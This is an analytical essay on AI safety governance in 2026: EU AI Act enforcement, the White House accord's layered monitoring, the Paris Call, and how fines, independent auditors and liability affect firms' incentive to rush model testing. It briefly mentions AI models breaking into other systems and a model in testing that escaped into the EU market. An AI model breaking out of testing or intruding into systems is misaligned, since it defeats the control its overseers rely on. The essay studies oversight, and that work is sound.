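The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could harm the public on a large scale. The Act is fairly general, so the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signers. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act.

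The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to examine at least four risks before release: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It chooses the criteria but has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

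Under the Code, companies must give both outside evaluators and their own staff enough time to design, run, debug and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods," so allowing 19 days would not automatically be a breach.

The UK AI Security Institute had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days in February 2026. The EU's duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The short access doesn't prove a breach, because the Code lets a company choose its evaluators and other evaluators may have had longer.

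A company can skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, or if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the full assessment. When comparing the two models, the company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The new model can later become the reference for the next one, so a series of small updates might add up to a large change without any outsider testing it.

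The AI Office should receive the company's full report by release day. But if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company immediately sends a shorter one explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable. Customers could then use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the detailed test results.

### Enforcement so far

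The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can demand documents, test a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It has few people to do this, with 36 staff in the evaluation unit according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

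In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. By early November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, including how many there were and whether any happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said several American states were investigating.

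The two companies' replies arrived on November 24. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might begin in December or January. The Commission had not announced any, and it had fined neither company. California will publish its first official summary of safety incidents, without company names, in 2027 at the earliest.

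Politics may make the Commission cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wanted the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

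1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

A board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor could be useful, because directors at these companies now hear most bad news from the executives responsible for the launch. But none of the four layers requires the auditor to finish before a release. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

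On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

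The government has separate, voluntary arrangements for testing models before release. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

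Voluntary promises to the White House have a mixed record. OpenAI and other companies made such promises to President Biden in 2023, and insiders later complained that tests of GPT-4o and o3 were rushed.

### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

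The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about threats and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signers also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. If they produce it, outsiders could compare companies' tests much more easily than by reading system cards.

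The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that the approach would never work without regulators to follow up.

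### How a common rule changes the incentive to rush

In the two-firm example, each firm earns 15 more by testing for 2 weeks instead of 12, whatever its rival does. A fine of more than 15 for short testing would remove that advantage if a regulator detected every case. Both firms would then test for 12 weeks and earn 65 each instead of 50. If the regulator caught only half the cases, the fine would have to exceed 30. The regulator can impose the fine before anyone is hurt, so the penalty doesn't depend on tracing a disaster back to the firm.

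Whether a fine deters rushing depends heavily on its size. Suppose that 100 in the example stands for $1 billion, so that rushing is worth an extra $150 million. California's $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, which would deter rushing if the company thought it had a more than 50% chance of paying in full. Neither law fines a company simply for testing too briefly, though. California can fine a company for breaking a promise, and the EU would have to show that the company's assessment was inadequate.

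Even a small fine may change behaviour if companies care about the publicity. SB 53 can also make a company's promise to test for longer more believable, which helps when each firm is willing to wait if its rival does too. But companies publish the reports when they release the model, which is too late to reassure a rival that is deciding how long to test.

### Companies and models outside the rules

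Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both autumn agreements, the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, while Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call. No Chinese company signed either. The AI Act reaches further because it covers any company that offers a model in the EU, but a company could avoid it by staying out of that market.

The rules for internal use leave a more serious gap. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to others. For models used internally, large companies send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Outsiders can't get those summaries through the state's public records law.

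The EU's Code covers development and internal use in principle. However, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Under this interpretation, the law applies to a model in testing only after the accident it is supposed to prevent. Some lawyers think the law doesn't apply to models in testing at all, so the Commission might have to defend even this limited interpretation in court.

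### Tests for show, and auditors paid by their clients

A company can satisfy a testing rule without learning much, for example by spending 20 business days repeating the same 30 scenarios. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to include open-ended testing, try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a badly designed test if staff at the AI Office read them.

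Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some plants got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI tests are much harder to check than chimney emissions, so auditors might be even more tempted to please a client.

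The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company, but it doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence. It also forbids companies to retaliate against outsiders who test a released model responsibly, and companies normally can't delay those outsiders' findings by more than 30 business days. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. A regulator or a shared fund could assign auditors instead. This fairly small change would probably do more for auditors' independence than a longer list of required tests.

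### Would stricter rules do more harm than good?

Rules can delay useful products, though SB 53 hardly does, since a company can publish its report on release day. A firm requirement for 20 business days of outside testing would delay some releases but not necessarily slow progress. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and a rule adds four weeks of testing to each. If research continues during the tests, each model arrives four weeks later, but models still come out three months apart, so the delay doesn't grow. Even a four-week delay would be a serious loss if the model could, for example, find security flaws before criminals did, so a rule should allow early release to a few defenders.

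Rules can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over more customers. The laws partly address this. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's Code lets smaller companies use simpler procedures and ask the AI Office for help. The voluntary agreements are more worrying because, under the White House accord, six very large companies meet to set standards for the industry and could easily choose ones that suit themselves.

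The third objection is that careful countries will lose to less careful ones. A four-week delay would use up about 15% of a six-month lead, but only in products sold to customers, because the company's researchers could keep using the model. Foreign companies that sell in the EU would face the same delay there. The objection is much stronger against a long pause or a rule that stops companies from using their own models for research. But those measures would do more to reduce the danger from internal use, so governments can't entirely avoid trading safety against competitiveness.

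### Can rivals agree to wait?

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree with each other to delay their models for safety reasons. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and keeping a product off the market looks a lot like restricting supply. A safety motive may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

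European competition law allows some agreements between rivals that improve products and share the benefits with consumers. But regulators have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree on technical standards. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies could likewise agree on a testing standard and then discourage each other from exceeding it.

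Other options carry much less legal risk. Any company can decide on its own to wait, and rivals can usually share test methods and warnings about dangers if they don't discuss prices or launch plans. They can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although private parties could still sue. The simplest solution is a law that sets the waiting period, because companies then wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

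### What liability adds

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives the company a reason to test even where no rule requires it. SB 53 leaves existing rights to sue in place. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. In the two-firm example, longer testing gives up 30 in revenue and reduces the chance of failure by 15 percentage points. If a failure would cause 1,000 in damage, longer testing prevents 150 of expected harm, five times the revenue given up, so a firm that tested for only 2 weeks would look negligent.

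Showing that its rivals tested just as briefly would not necessarily excuse the firm. In a 1932 case about a tugboat called the *T.J. Hooper*, an American appeals court held the owners liable because the tug lacked a working radio, which would have warned of a storm, even though most tug companies did not provide radios.

It is harder to prove that the short testing caused the harm. A victim usually has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented it. If another week of testing would have had only a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the company can argue that the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed anyway, and it might win even if the extra week was clearly worthwhile.

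EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt rules that let people harmed by defective software claim compensation without proving negligence. The rules protect only individuals, so they would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

Liability can also discourage testing, because a worrying result is evidence that the company knew about the danger. An executive who fears a lawsuit might prefer not to commission the test. A legal duty to test and report the results removes that option, so liability works better with such a duty than on its own.
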